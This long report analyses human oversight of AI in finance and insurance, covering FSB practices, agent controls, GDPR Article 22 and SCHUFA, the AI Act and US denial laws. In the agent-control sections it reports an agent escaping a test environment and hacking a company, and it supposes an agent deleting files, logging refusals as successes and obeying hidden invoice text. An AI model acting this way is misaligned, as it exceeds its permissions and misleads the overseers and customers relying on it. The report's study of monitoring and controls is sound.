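The bank could instead send people only the 4% of decisions with the lowest confidence scores. Reviewing these 400 decisions a day would take 33 hours of work, or about five reviewers. The Financial Stability Board also gives a low confidence score as an example of when a person should intervene.

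When reviewers check only the decisions a system marks as uncertain, they have far less work, but they never see the errors the system makes with high confidence. Suppose they check 400 of 10,000 decisions, and 300 of the 10,000 are wrong. If 100 of these errors are among the 400 uncertain cases, the other 200 are among the 9,600 decisions that nobody checks, so even perfect reviewers would miss two-thirds of the errors.

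Errors of this kind are common when the training data is wrong. A system trained on hundreds of files that mislabel burst pipes as seepage will probably misclassify the next burst pipe with a high confidence score.

The bank should therefore also review a random sample of the confident decisions. Checking 100 of the 9,600 each day takes just over eight hours, so the bank would need slightly more than one extra reviewer. If the reviewers recognise every error, after 20 working days they will have found about 42 errors in 2,000 decisions, a rate of 2.1%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.7%, which means the system makes roughly 140 to 260 confident errors a day.

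Reviewing the sample corrects hardly any of those errors directly, but it can show where they come from. If 30 of the 42 involve customers who recently changed their names, the bank can send all such customers to a reviewer until the developers fix the problem.

Staffing also affects whether the bank can use its kill switch. With six reviewers instead of 119, it can handle about 500 decisions a day by hand. If it halts the system on Monday morning, it will have a backlog of 9,500 by Monday evening. A manager who knows this will hesitate to halt the system even when she should.

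The FSB's alternative to complete shutdown is a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation. A bank could first stop its AI lending system from rejecting applicants, then stop it from approving large loans, and finally return to an older scorecard that its staff understand. The bank would need to practise this handover while it still has staff who know the scorecard. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report identifies workforce deskilling as a risk of AI.

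### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board published its consultation on 10 June 2026 and its final report on 15 October. Both contain 12 practices, four on firm-wide governance and eight on individual systems over their lifecycle.

| Practice | What a firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Have directors and senior managers align AI with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk |
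| 2. Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible for what |
| 3. AI risk management | Record and assess its uses of AI within its existing framework for managing risk |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Update its skills, governance and controls as AI changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Judge how important and how risky each use is, before launch and afterwards |
| 6. Selection of technology | Choose systems that suit the business need and the risk |
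| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete, reliable and secure |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Understand how systems produce results, and prefer explainable systems or add controls where appropriate |
| 9. Performance management | Test and monitor systems in proportion to their risk |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to each use's risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber security | Include threats to and from AI in its security tests, and share information about them |
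| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage its dependence on AI suppliers, and plan for their failure |

The practices are voluntary. The FSB describes them as a menu and expects more from a large bank that uses AI in critical functions than from a small lender that uses it to sort emails.

Under the tenth practice, human oversight is effective only if it improves decisions, prevents harm or provides redress. Firms should design systems so that staff can assess the outputs, and should reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. They should also record when people override the system and use those records to improve both the system and the oversight. A firm that buys a system should ask how far the vendor designed it for human oversight and who supervises updates to the model. Otherwise, an update could change how a claims summariser behaves after a handler has tested it, without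 the handler knowing.

The FSB also advises firms to assign monitoring of a live system to people who did not help design or develop it, with the aim of objectivity, as in validation. However, these people know less about the model and may not realise, for instance, that it has never worked well for customers who recently moved from abroad. A written handover can partly solve this problem, and the FSB recommends documenting who is responsible at each stage and training people for that stage.

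### Reviewers who approve everything

The Financial Stability Board wants firms that use AI agents to look for patterns in how people review those agents. It says firms should investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping, and overrides that suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong aims.

Whether a long run of approvals suggests carelessness depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. Suppose a reviewer has approved 400 recommendations in a row. If 3% of the recommendations are wrong and she usually catches half of the errors, she would reject about six on average. The chance that she would reject none is only about 0.2%, so her manager should find out what happened. But if only 0.2% of the recommendations are wrong and she still catches half of the errors, the chance of 400 straight approvals is about 67%,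 and her record is not unusual.

The manager therefore needs to know the error rate before he can interpret her approvals. He can estimate it by asking someone else to check a random sample of the same recommendations without seeing her answers.

He should then look at her working conditions before he blames her. She may have only 72 seconds for each file, or may have to go through three menus to find the repairer's report. If her employer punishes high approval rates, she can protect herself by rejecting a few recommendations each day for show. This is a good reason to follow the FSB's advice and reward the quality of reviews instead of the number of overrides.

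### The industry's response and the final report

Comments on the consultation were due by 22 July. Respondents included the American Bankers Association, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association and associations of German and Spanish banks (FSB, 2026). JPMorganChase wrote that it was "strongly aligned" with the FSB's approach.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an industry body, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of AI's benefits and risks and welcomed the recognition that failing to adopt AI can also be risky. But GFMA (2026) wanted the practices to remain proportionate and based on principles, and opposed turning them or the case studies into prescriptive requirements.

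The association's argument about the case studies has merit, because a procedure that works at a bank with 200 validators could be impractical at a lender with two. But almost any firm can claim to follow broad principles. A bank with one exhausted reviewer for 10,000 decisions can call its oversight "appropriate" unless a supervisor asks how many errors the reviewer catches.

Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will probably influence supervision, even though they create no new international standard. The law firm advises financial institutions to compare their own governance with the practices and to keep a central inventory of their AI systems.

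The FSB's final report is still voluntary, but it is firmer about agents. DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks after the consultation. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses. The FSB also says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval.

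The change is smaller than the headline suggests. The June draft already recommended that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, including high-risk actions and steps outside its original task. The final version also does not conflict with the doubts about human-in-the-loop oversight that Alexander reported in May, because a trigger requires a person's approval only for the actions that most need it.

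The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

This is an improvement, although the old comparison of an agent to a new clerk had some merit, since both need an identity, a manager and a spending limit. But a clerk told to clear the backlog by Friday knows she shouldn't do it by deleting the files, while a firm cannot assume that an agent will respect an unwritten limit.

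### Guidance from US and UK supervisors

On 4 November 2026, the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) as Bulletin 2026-54. The framework is meant to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", or SI, in the normal course of business. The US administration has used this term for all AI since September 2026, so the framework covers even ordinary tools such as document summarisers.

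The bulletin matters most for generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 had excluded. Examiners may expect more independent validation where the consequences are more serious, so a bank should prepare for harder questions about an agent that moves customers' money than about one that books meeting rooms.

The framework is supervisory guidance, not a regulation. Under a rule the OCC adopted in 2021, such guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners may not cite a bank for violating it. A bank still has good reason to take the framework into account, because it sets out how examiners should assess the bank's systems.

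In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in October 2026. It drew on AI Live Testing and its Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can experiment with AI. In an article republished by LawFuel, Latham & Watkins explains that the examples should help firms apply the existing regulatory framework to AI.

That framework includes the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the rules that hold senior managers personally accountable. The home insurer is therefore answerable for refusing a valid burst pipe claim whichever form of oversight it chose, even though no AI regulation required a handler to read the file.

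Examples are easier to learn from than principles, and a firm can compare its own arrangements with them. But examples go out of date quickly because vendors release new models every few months, and a firm whose system resembles none of the examples still has to use its own judgment.

### Approval triggers and spending limits for agents

The home insurer's agent takes 20,000 actions a day on 500 claims. People cannot sensibly approve them all, so the insurer has to choose which ones need approval. It might require a claims handler's approval before the agent refuses a claim, pays more than £500, sends money to a bank account the customer added that week, or opens a file unrelated to the claim.

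Someone who knows claims should help choose these triggers, because a fraud investigator would think of the new bank account, while a developer would probably think of large payments.

The triggers also have to produce no more requests than the reviewers can handle. If 5% of 20,000 daily actions need approval, reviewers will receive 1,000 requests a day. At five minutes each, these would take about 12 people working seven hours. Even at 30 seconds each, which is too short to read a repairer's report, they would take one person eight hours and 20 minutes. An insurer with three reviewers would have to drop some of the triggers or accept long delays. If it did neither, the reviewers would start approving requests without reading them.

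The agent should not be left to decide alone whether it has reached a trigger. If the insurer only instructs it to ask before paying more than £500, it may misread the instruction, or a customer may trick it with hidden text in an invoice. It is safer for the payment software to reject any larger sum unless a handler has approved it. The Financial Stability Board suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that an agent prepares a payment and a person sends it. For transactions above a certain value, it suggests human approval or dual authorisation, in which two parties must consent.

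A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent that pays £500 on each of 500 claims in a day will spend £250,000 without anyone's approval. It could also settle a £900 claim in two payments of £450, perhaps only because the carpet and the ceiling have separate invoices. The insurer therefore also needs limits per claim and per day. If the agent normally pays out £40,000 a day, a daily cap of £60,000 would stop a serious fault long before it cost £250,000. The cap would also stop the agent on the day after a storm, so a handler should be available to raise it.

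### Permissions and monitoring by other AI systems

Spending limits don't stop an agent from reading or deleting data. The Financial Stability Board recommends the principle of least privilege, under which an agent and any agents it directs receive only the permissions their tasks require. A claims agent may need to read the policy and the repairer's report, but it doesn't need to see the customer's medical history, change her bank details or delete anything.

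Narrow permissions work even when nobody is watching, but they can fail. The Express Tribune mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An insurer therefore also needs to record and monitor what an agent does, because the agent may not stay within its permissions.

The FSB advises firms to give each agent its own identifier and to log the data and tools it uses, its reasoning at each decision and the final outcome. Staff can then look for agents that consult more databases than their task requires. The log should also show how the agent interpreted success. If an agent told to resolve claims quickly has recorded 80 refusals as successes, the executive in charge of claims will know to rewrite its instructions.

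Nobody can read all of these logs. The Asian Banker reports that, according to the FSB, an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them, so people may need another AI agent to help monitor the steps.

Suppose 20 of the home insurer's 20,000 daily actions are harmful, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It will produce about 218 alerts a day, of which 18 are real. At five minutes per alert, checking them takes about 18 hours a day, the work of two to three reviewers. This takes far less staff time than having people approve every action. But the reviewers will see about 11 false alarms for every real one and may start dismissing alerts by habit. The system will also miss two harmful actions a day.

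The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same language model. If the agent reads "gradual seepage" in a summary and refuses the claim, a monitor that reads the same summary will probably find nothing wrong. It is more likely to catch the mistake if it reads the repairer's original report. People should also check a random sample of the actions that produced no alert, just as a bank should sample its system's confident decisions.

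The insurer still has to decide what the monitor may do by itself. It could let the monitor pause the agent, since a mistaken pause usually just delays some claims, but require a person to restart it. The FSB holds that the firm and its people remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. That accountability has little practical effect unless the person who restarts the agent first finds out why it stopped.

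## When the law treats human review as meaningful

Several laws protect customers from decisions that software makes alone, so each needs a test for whether a person has really taken part. For example, if a lender's software refuses a customer's loan, she may have a right to ask a person to review the decision. But if a credit officer spent ten seconds confirming the refusal, the lender may argue that a person has already reviewed it.

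Whether human review counts as meaningful depends under some laws on the reviewer's power to change the result, and under others on what she considered before deciding. In the leading European judgment, the court relied heavily on how often the result followed the score.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

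Credit agencies long argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only calculated scores and their clients made the decisions. SCHUFA, a German agency, made this argument to a woman known in court as OQ, after a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and remove entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets.

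A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score could itself be the decision. The reasoning in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, runs as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
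3. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically.
4. According to the German court, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected the applicant.
5. Therefore, the score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to OQ. She would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

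The fourth step is the most important for human oversight, and it rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding. The Court did not set a percentage. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, the score is almost certainly the decision. If it reads their payslips and refuses 60, the agency has a good argument that the bank decided. National courts will have to decide the cases in between.

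A score that counts as a decision can still be legal. The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the customer never invokes it, but the article has three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

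The judgment's meaning is less clear for a lender that builds its own model and has a credit officer confirm the results. This arrangement leaves no gap in protection, because the lender knows how its model works. The lender could argue that the officer makes the decision, however often she agrees with the model. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the more cautious view that a reviewer who typically follows the score may no longer keep a lender outside Article 22. This seems the better reading, since the Court wanted to prevent firms from getting round the article, and having an officer routinely approve the model's results would be an easy way to do so.

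Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 support it too. They warn that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The claims handler who could only add a note about the burst pipe would fail on authority, and her manager, who had never handled a claim, would probably fail on competence.

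### Rulings and proposals since SCHUFA

The Court returned to credit scores on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian telephone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports that the Court found the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes that the Court also reaffirmed that calculating a score can be an automated decision, even though the telephone company might look like the decision-maker.

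Sending the customer a complicated formula does not satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that a firm might tell her how much changes to her personal data would have affected the result. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues from SCHUFA and national cases that explainable AI is essential for meeting the article's transparency obligations.

Two regulators acted on these principles in September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. In the Austrian case, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute, using a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The Austrian authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part.

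The authority held that both companies had made automated decisions. It accepted that the supplier could rely on the exception for contracts but reprimanded it for telling the customer too little. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent, so the authority barred it from calculating her score for automated decisions unless she agreed. In Hamburg, the regulator fined a financial company €492,000 because it had rejected credit card applications automatically and answered customers' questions with boilerplate.

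These cases show that an authority may reconstruct what happened minute by minute, so a lender that describes its officers' review as careful should expect someone to check the timestamps. They don't show how much a reviewer has to do, because neither firm claimed that a person had reviewed the refusal.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the proposal, a lender could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

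The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council was heading into talks with the Parliament and the Commission. Existing rules remain fully in force until the institutions agree, according to the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*.

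### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act concerns whether a firm has equipped people to oversee an AI system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in a particular decision. The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

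The duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and systems that assess consumers' creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

Article 14 concerns the provider's design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

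- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. For example, a company that sells credit software could show the main reasons for each score and include a button that reverses a refusal. It could also tell the lender to have a second officer check large loans.

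Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Competence should include domain expertise, such as the ability to read a self-employed applicant's accounts.

Both articles leave a large gap because they require that an overseer be able to override the system, but not that she examine any particular decision. A lender could install a working override button, appoint a well-trained officer to use it and then give her 600 files a day. The duty to provide support should rule this out, since time is the support she most needs, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

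These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring and life and health insurance. According to the preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Providers will also have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

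Systems already in use by that date will stay exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without complying with Article 14 or Article 26. But lenders retrain their models, and the amendment does not specify whether changing a model's weights while keeping the same inputs counts as a significant design change. A cautious lender would comply anyway, especially as it will probably have to replace the model eventually.

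The amendment also weakened the Act's general duty on training. Firms that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Until December 2027, this is the main training duty the Act imposes on a lender whose officers review credit scores.

### EIOPA's opinion on other insurance systems

Most insurance AI, including software for pricing motor and home insurance and for handling claims, is not high-risk under the Act. If the home insurer that mistook a burst pipe for seepage were in the EU, its claims system would not have to satisfy Article 14 even after 2027.

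EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, covers these systems in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, dated 6 August 2025 and addressed to national supervisors. The opinion explains how existing insurance law, such as the duty to have effective internal controls, applies to AI, and it creates no new requirements.

An insurer should first assess how much harm a system could do. EIOPA's criteria include how many customers the system affects, how vulnerable they are, how autonomously the system acts and whether the insurance is compulsory. The insurer should then choose controls in proportion to the risk.

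EIOPA sets out what each role in an insurer should do to oversee AI. Directors are responsible for the firm's overall use of AI and need to know enough about its risks. Compliance and audit staff verify that the use is lawful, the data protection officer checks the handling of personal data, and actuaries control the systems within their remit, such as those used to calculate reserves. An insurer may outsource some oversight work but stays responsible for it. Staff need training suited to their roles to oversee AI effectively, and they should help identify and reduce bias.

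This list includes underwriters and claims handlers only as "relevant staff". The opinion covers committees and functions in much more detail than the person who reads the repairer's report. It contains no test of whether someone has meaningfully reviewed a refusal.

Like the Financial Stability Board, EIOPA lets firms compensate with more human oversight when they cannot fully explain a system and no suitable alternative exists. This works better for software that assesses photographs of damaged cars than for an opaque fraud score, because a claims handler can look at the photographs herself.

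Customers should be able to ask how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them and receive an answer in plain language. They should also have a way to complain, although an insurer's ordinary complaints procedure will normally be enough. In August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA will examine how national supervisors have handled these matters.

The GDPR still applies to such systems. If software alone refuses a large claim for a flooded kitchen, the customer has a good argument that the refusal significantly affects her, however the AI Act classifies the software.

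### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules have applied since February 2026. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

The Act does not fully define "meaningful". It requires firms to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can also make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful.

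The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already described what it expects of reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection. They should take an active part and not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, and consider the available data and other relevant factors. They need the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator warns that automation bias and uninterpretable outputs can each make a decision solely automated in practice, even when a person signs it.

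The change that matters more to firms is that the UK now generally allows decisions that fail the test and so count as solely automated, whereas Article 22 still prohibits most of them in the EU unless an exception applies. UK firms must tell the customer about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. They still face stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as medical records, so a life insurer has less freedom than a motor insurer.

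This gives UK firms an incentive to present a cursory review as meaningful. If the home insurer's software refuses the burst pipe claim and nobody looks at it, the customer has a legal right to have a person review the decision. If a handler glances at the refusal first and the insurer successfully argues that this was a meaningful review, the customer loses that right. She can still complain to the insurer and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but she is worse off than if the insurer had admitted that the decision was automated. A strict reading of "meaningful" is therefore in her interest. An insurer that doubts whether its reviewers meet the test can offer every customer a proper second review.

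### US laws that reserve denials to clinicians

Some US states go further when health insurers decide, before agreeing to pay for a treatment, whether it is medically necessary. These states require a clinician to make any decision to refuse.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software to help, but not software that relies solely on data about groups of patients.

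This is the most specific of the tests, because it specifies both the person and what she must consider. It covers only refusals and other restrictions on care, so software can approve a scan in two seconds without breaking the law. This is sensible, since mistaken refusals usually do more harm than mistaken approvals.

At least four other states passed related laws in 2025.

| State | Law | Main rule | In force |
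|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120 | A licensed clinician decides medical necessity after considering the individual patient | January 2025 |
| Texas | SB 815 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, even in part | September 2025 |
| Maryland | HB 820 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical necessity | January 2026 |
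| Arizona | HB 2175 | A medical director individually reviews each refusal and uses independent medical judgment | July 2026 |

Legislators in other states have since considered similar bills, so the number is probably higher now. It also depends on which rules one counts. Nebraska's rule is much weaker than Arizona's, because an insurer can satisfy "not the sole basis" by considering almost any second factor.

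The laws don't cover many patients. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public insurance for older people, follow federal rules instead. Those rules also require a physician or other suitable professional to review a refusal based on medical necessity, and the plan must consider the individual patient's circumstances.

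### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

In two lawsuits, the plaintiffs allege that software in practice made the decisions that clinicians formally made. Both began in 2023, before SB 1120, so neither will directly test that law.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Policyholders sued in California that July, alleging that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

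Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as a simple tool that matches diagnosis codes with procedure codes, uses no AI and mostly speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. The judge made no finding about how long any doctor spent on a file, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would then have a case.

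In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for Medicare Advantage patients' stays in nursing homes. UnitedHealth replies that physicians, not the tool, make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

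In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith, but he did not find that the software had replaced the physicians. The contract claim matters for oversight because the plan documents described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions. An insurer that promises its customers a human decision may have to deliver one, even if no AI law applies.

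The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, if 10,000 patients were refused, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, but nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, though many of them may have been too ill to try.

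A US Senate subcommittee's majority staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of the process during that period. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the figures alone cannot show whether the software, a change in policy or a different mix of patients caused it.

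### Three reviewers under these tests

The laws differ both in what they expect of a reviewer and in what happens if she falls short.

| Rule | What the person must do | What follows if she does too little |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Influence the decision, with authority, competence and the relevant data | The firm needs an exception, and usually has to offer human review on request |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | From December 2027, regulators can fine a provider or deployer that failed to equip her |
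| EIOPA's opinion | Oversee the system in proportion to its risk | A national supervisor may ask for better controls |
| UK Act of 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The firm may usually go ahead, but must offer a hearing and human review |
| California's SB 1120 | Decide medical necessity after considering the individual patient | The refusal is unlawful |

Suppose a health insurer's doctor selects 50 refusals and signs them with one click. If the refusals concern medical necessity, the insurer has broken California law, because the doctor has not considered any of the patients, even though she is licensed and has the power to refuse. Her review would probably fail the European and UK tests too, and the failure would be more serious because both regimes restrict automated decisions that use health data.

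The insurer's best defence is that doctors exercised their judgment earlier, when they wrote the rule the software applies. This defence works for some refusals. If the policy excludes cosmetic surgery for everyone, there is no clinical question and SB 1120 does not require a clinician. But if a vitamin test is necessary for some patients and wasteful for others, the doctors who wrote the rule could not have considered the individual patient. The defence would be stronger in Nebraska, where the insurer only has to show that AI was not the sole basis for the refusal.

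The AI Act would add little here because its high-risk class covers the pricing of health insurance but not private insurers' decisions on claims. A European patient would have to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

A loan officer may be well trained, see the complete file and have full authority to override a credit score, yet have refused every one of the last 500 applicants with a poor score. The lender can make a good case that it has complied with Article 26, which concerns whom it appointed and how it supports her. The SCHUFA judgment, however, counts against the lender, because a poor score has led to refusal every time. Even if she sometimes refuses applicants with good scores for her own reasons, the score still determines the outcome for applicants with poor ones.

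However, her record could mean that she defers to the score, or that she reads each file and reaches the same conclusion because the model is good. The refusal rate is the same either way, so a court that looked only at the rate would treat a diligent officer like a careless one. The UK guidance handles this better because its test is whether she weighs the recommendation against other information.

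To test whether she uses her own judgment, the lender could hide the scores on a random sample of 100 files, ask her to decide them, and compare her decisions with the model's. If she approves 30 of the applicants whom the model rates as poor risks, her perfect agreement with the model when she can see the scores is deference. The lender should also keep her notes. A note that an applicant's main customer has just gone bankrupt is good evidence of judgment, while 500 notes that read "agree with score" are evidence against it.

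A reviewer who sees only an applicant's name, a score of 412 and two buttons has nothing to weigh the score against, even if she has full authority and plenty of time. She cannot consider the relevant data, as the European guidelines advise, or take other factors into account, as the UK guidance expects. In California, a clinician in the same position could not lawfully refuse care.

Overriding the score more often would not by itself make her review more meaningful. Suppose she starts approving a random one in ten applicants with poor scores. A poor score now leads to refusal in 90% of cases instead of 100%, so on a purely statistical reading of SCHUFA she looks slightly more independent, but she has not considered any applicant's case more carefully. A court should ask what her overrides were based on before it counts them in the lender's favour.

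Responsibility for the empty screen depends on who designed it. If the vendor's software cannot show the reasons for a score or the data behind it, the vendor will struggle to demonstrate under Article 14 that overseers can interpret the output. If the software offers this information and the lender switched it off to save time, the lender has withheld the support that Article 26 requires. In either case, the lender should let the reviewer see the payslips and phone the applicant.

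## Whether human reviewers improve decisions

A credit officer can meet every legal test of meaningful review and still cause her employer to make more mistakes than it would make without her. This happens if she reverses more right decisions than wrong ones, even if she reads each file, weighs the score against the payslips and has full authority to overrule it.

### The arithmetic of yes-or-no decisions

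The arithmetic from the home insurer's claims review also gives the error rate that remains afterwards. If a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *h* of those and mistakenly reverses a share *f* of the right ones, the remaining error rate is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors she misses, and the second counts the errors she adds.

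| System's error rate (*e*) | Wrong decisions she corrects (*h*) | Right decisions she reverses (*f*) | Error rate after review | Share of her overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 5.8% | 44% |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 2.8% | 38% |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally skilled, but the one in the bottom row makes decisions worse because she works with a better system.

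The right-hand column shows that review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. Reversing one decision in ten at random, by contrast, would raise a 5% error rate to 14%.

The formula gives every error the same weight, but some errors do more harm than others. The reviewer in the bottom row is still worth having if the average error she corrects does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as the average error she adds. The formula also leaves out her salary, the delay to customers, and decisions such as setting interest rates, where an answer can be slightly wrong. In the formula, *h* and *f* are fixed, but a reviewer will catch fewer errors with one minute per file than with ten.

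### Reviewers who see only what the model sees

Ben Green, the critic of oversight policies, has run experiments on this question. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant estimated the chance of default on each of 40 loans that the online lender Lending Club had issued in 2015. Participants saw the seven facts that the researchers' model used, such as the borrower's income and credit score. One group saw only these facts, and another also saw the model's prediction.

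The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. Someone who estimated a 20% risk would score 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted. People who worked alone averaged 0.757, people who saw the model's prediction averaged 0.802, and the model averaged 0.823. Seeing the prediction closed about two-thirds of the gap between people and the model, but a lender would still have gotten more accurate estimates by using the model alone.

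Participants were also poor at judging their own performance and the model's. Confident participants were no more accurate than less confident ones, and in two of the loan groups they were less accurate.

One objection to the experiment is that these participants were not credit officers. Another is that they had only the same seven facts as the model, so they could improve on it only by weighing those facts better than a statistical method built for that purpose. Researchers have practical reasons to limit the information this way. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tests an assistant that explains loan recommendations in conversation, uses applications with eleven features, partly because people's reasoning is easier to study when the decision depends on those features alone. Such an experiment leaves out anything a credit officer could learn by phoning the applicant's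 employer.

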